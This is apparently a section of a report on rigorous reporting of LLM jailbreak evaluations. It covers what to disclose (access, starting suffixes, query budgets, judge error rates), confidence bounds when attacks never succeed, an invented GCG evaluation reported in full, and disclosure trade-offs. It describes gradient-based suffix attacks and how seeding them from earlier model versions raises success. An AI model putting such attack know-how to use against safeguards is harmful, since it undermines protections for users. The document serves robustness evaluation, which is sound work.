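The benchmarks standardize the test more than the attack effort. *HarmBench* (2024) provides 510 requests and compares attacks and models by ASR. It also fixes response length, because longer responses had lower success rates. *JailbreakBench* (2024) archives attacks so that others can reproduce the results. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), each entry includes the attack's settings, its success rate and the number of queries to the target. These entries record effort for the finished attack but omit the work of developing it.

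### What to report, and why

Two evaluators can report the same ASR and still differ in all of the following ways. Each of them can change the result or what it means, so a report on an attack should include:

- The attacker's access to the model, and which filters were running. An attack that needs the weights doesn't show how many queries an outsider would need.
- The starting text and where it came from. On Meta-SecAlign-8B, 5,000 more steps on a suffix from a cold search achieved nothing, while five more steps on a suffix from a better search broke 78% of prompts. The source model's robustness matters too. In a competition with more than 250,000 attacks on 13 models, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* found that attacks on robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the reverse.
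- The models and requests used to develop the attack. ADV-LLM's success rate on Llama-3 was 69% on its training requests and 24% on new ones.
- The number of steps, candidates per step and queries to the target. A step can involve 16 candidates or 512.
- The FLOPs or money spent, with the text lengths, hardware and prices behind the calculation. Readers can then find errors and redo the sum when prices change.
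- The fixed cost of developing the attack, separately from the marginal cost of each further request. An attacker who downloads the attack pays only the second.
- The number of restarts and attempts per request, since an ASR for the best of 50 attempts isn't comparable with one for a single attempt.
- The stopping rule. A search that stops at the first flagged response can end on a false alarm, and one that stops when progress stalls may leave much of its budget unused.
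- The effort spent on tuning, including failed versions and people's hours. An attack that nobody adapted to the target may fail because of poor settings.
- The judge's error rates for each model and attack, measured on a sample that people have labeled.
- The success rate at several budgets, so that readers can see whether it was still rising. Against the larger gpt-oss, it rose from 46% to 72% between 50 and 100 attempts.

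Evaluators have to plan for this before they start. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments because the logs from earlier studies weren't detailed enough to recalculate the ASRs. A log that records the step number, response and judge's verdict for every attempt is enough to report most of the items on the list.

### What zero successes can show

An attack that fails on all 50 test requests might still succeed on others. The usual margin-of-error formula gives a success rate of 0% ± 0%, which understates the uncertainty. Bootstrapping gives the same result, because resampling 50 failures can only produce failures.

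The Wilson interval, which Wan and colleagues use, avoids this. It includes every true success rate *p* for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors. When the observed rate is zero, the highest such *p* satisfies

$$p = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{3.84}{n+3.84}$$

For 50 requests, this is 7.1%. For 200, it is 1.9%, and getting below 1% takes 381 requests.

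The *n* in the formula counts independent requests. If an evaluator makes 100 attempts at each of 50 requests and all 5,000 fail, the limit for the share of requests this attack can break is still 7.1%. Near-duplicates don't count as independent either. HarmBench found only 58 different requests among AdvBench's 520. If an attack fails on all 520, the formula gives a limit of 0.7% with *n* = 520, but a more realistic 6.2% with *n* = 58.

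The upper limit also applies only to the attack that failed. Universal suffixes from a cold start broke 0 of 198 new prompts on SecAlign-defended Llama-3, which gives an upper limit of 1.9%. A suffix found through the checkpoints broke 75.3% of the same prompts. Both results are correct, because the 1.9% limit applies only to the cold-start suffixes. It doesn't cover another run of the same search, which might find a better suffix.

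If an attack never reaches the target success rate, printing the largest budget tested, such as "not reached in 10 steps", would be clearer than printing infinity, as Ehghaghi and colleagues do. A reader could take infinity to mean that the model can't be broken.

### One evaluation, reported in full

Suppose a small team tests version 2 of an open 8-billion-parameter model. Its attack fails on all 50 requests, and the team concludes in its draft report that "the model is robust". The details below are invented and based on 500 steps taking 25 minutes on an A100 that rents for $1.50 an hour.

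| Item | What the team reports |
|---|---|
| Access | Weights and gradients; no filters around the model |
| Starting text | A 20-token suffix that broke 9 of 10 requests on version 1 |
| Development | Version 1 only, with 10 requests that are not in the test |
| Steps and queries | 500 steps per search, 512 candidates per step |
| Compute | 8.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs per request, without the responses and judge |
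| Marginal cost | 50 GPU-minutes, or $1.25, per request |
| Fixed cost | 16.5 GPU-hours, or about $25, and two days of an engineer's time |
| Restarts | Two searches per request, with different random seeds |
| Stopping rule | 500 steps, or a harmful answer that a person has confirmed |
| Tuning | Three settings, tried on the 10 development requests |
| Judge error | 31 of 5,000 responses flagged, all wrongly; 6 of 40 known harmful answers missed |
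| Curve | No success at any step; average loss fell from 14 to 12 in the last 100 steps |

Some of these entries change the conclusion. The judge's 31 false alarms would have produced an ASR of up to 62% if each had ended the attack on a different request. The judge also misses 15% of harmful answers, which raises the upper limit from 7.1% to about 8.4%. The success curve is flat at zero, but the loss was still falling, so the search hadn't finished. Running ten of the searches to 5,000 steps would show whether more computation helps, but it would take about 38 more GPU-hours, nearly as much as the 42 for the whole test.

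The data support a narrower claim than the one in the draft:

> With access to the model's weights, our GCG search failed to jailbreak the model on any of the 50 requests (95% upper limit on the success rate: about 8%). We ran two 500-step searches per request, starting from a suffix that worked on version 1. Each request took 50 minutes on one A100, and the loss was still falling when we stopped. We did not test prompts written by people or by language models.

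The team can't yet say that version 2 is more robust than version 1. The suffix worked on 9 of 10 requests on version 1, but it was optimized for those requests, while the 50 requests used to test version 2 were new. To compare the versions, the team would have to run the same search on version 1 with the same 50 requests.

### Objections

Publishing most items on the list would help attackers little, because they are numbers, such as a count of 500 search steps. The team can also say where its starting suffix came from without printing the suffix. Some risk remains, because attackers who read that a suffix from version 1 breaks version 2 in five minutes know exactly where to begin. In such cases, the developer can give the full report to a regulator and publish a summary, as under the EU code, or publish the details after a fix. Under the code, signatories can't normally delay publication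 of an outside evaluator's findings by more than 30 business days if the evaluator follows their disclosure rules.

If researchers withhold their attacks, others can't rerun them on new models. JailbreakBench's developers published the attack prompts. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* acknowledges that researchers have hesitated to publish such prompts, but argues that published attacks can serve as training data for defenses. This argument is stronger for attacks on old open models than for attacks that still work on a commercial service.

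Small teams can follow this list even if strong tests are too expensive for them, because it requires only an accurate description of the test they ran. A team with $100 can publish a useful result as long as it doesn't claim more than $100 of searching can show. The invented evaluation cost about $88 in computing.

Small teams can also make up for a limited budget by giving the attacker an advantage, such as telling testers exactly how the defenses work or loosening the defenses. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends this because real attackers may put in much more effort than a red team can. If attacks still fail on a weakened system, that is better evidence of robustness than the same failure on the full one. If they succeed, the team has to say that it weakened the system, since the attack might not work on the real one. The EU code lets small companies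 give less detail in their reports.

The most serious objection is that developers can manipulate a price. A company sets its own price per query, so it can double the dollar cost of a jailbreak without making the model any harder to break. It can also raise the reported cost by choosing a slow attack, counting testers' time at a high hourly rate, or training the model against the attacks in a public test. Someone selling a new attack has the opposite incentive and can make it look cheap by leaving out development costs.

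Reporting queries, FLOPs and hours alongside the price prevents the simplest of these tricks, because anyone can recalculate the cost at a standard rate. The best protection against the others is to let outsiders attack the model and to report the cheapest attack anyone has found. A developer then gains nothing by publishing an expensive attack if an outsider has a cheaper one. Training against known attacks is harder to counter, and evaluators need new attacks for each model, as in CAISI's test. Results from different years are then harder to compare, because the attacks change along with the models. Evaluators can partly correct for this by also running the new attacks on an older model whose weights are still available.
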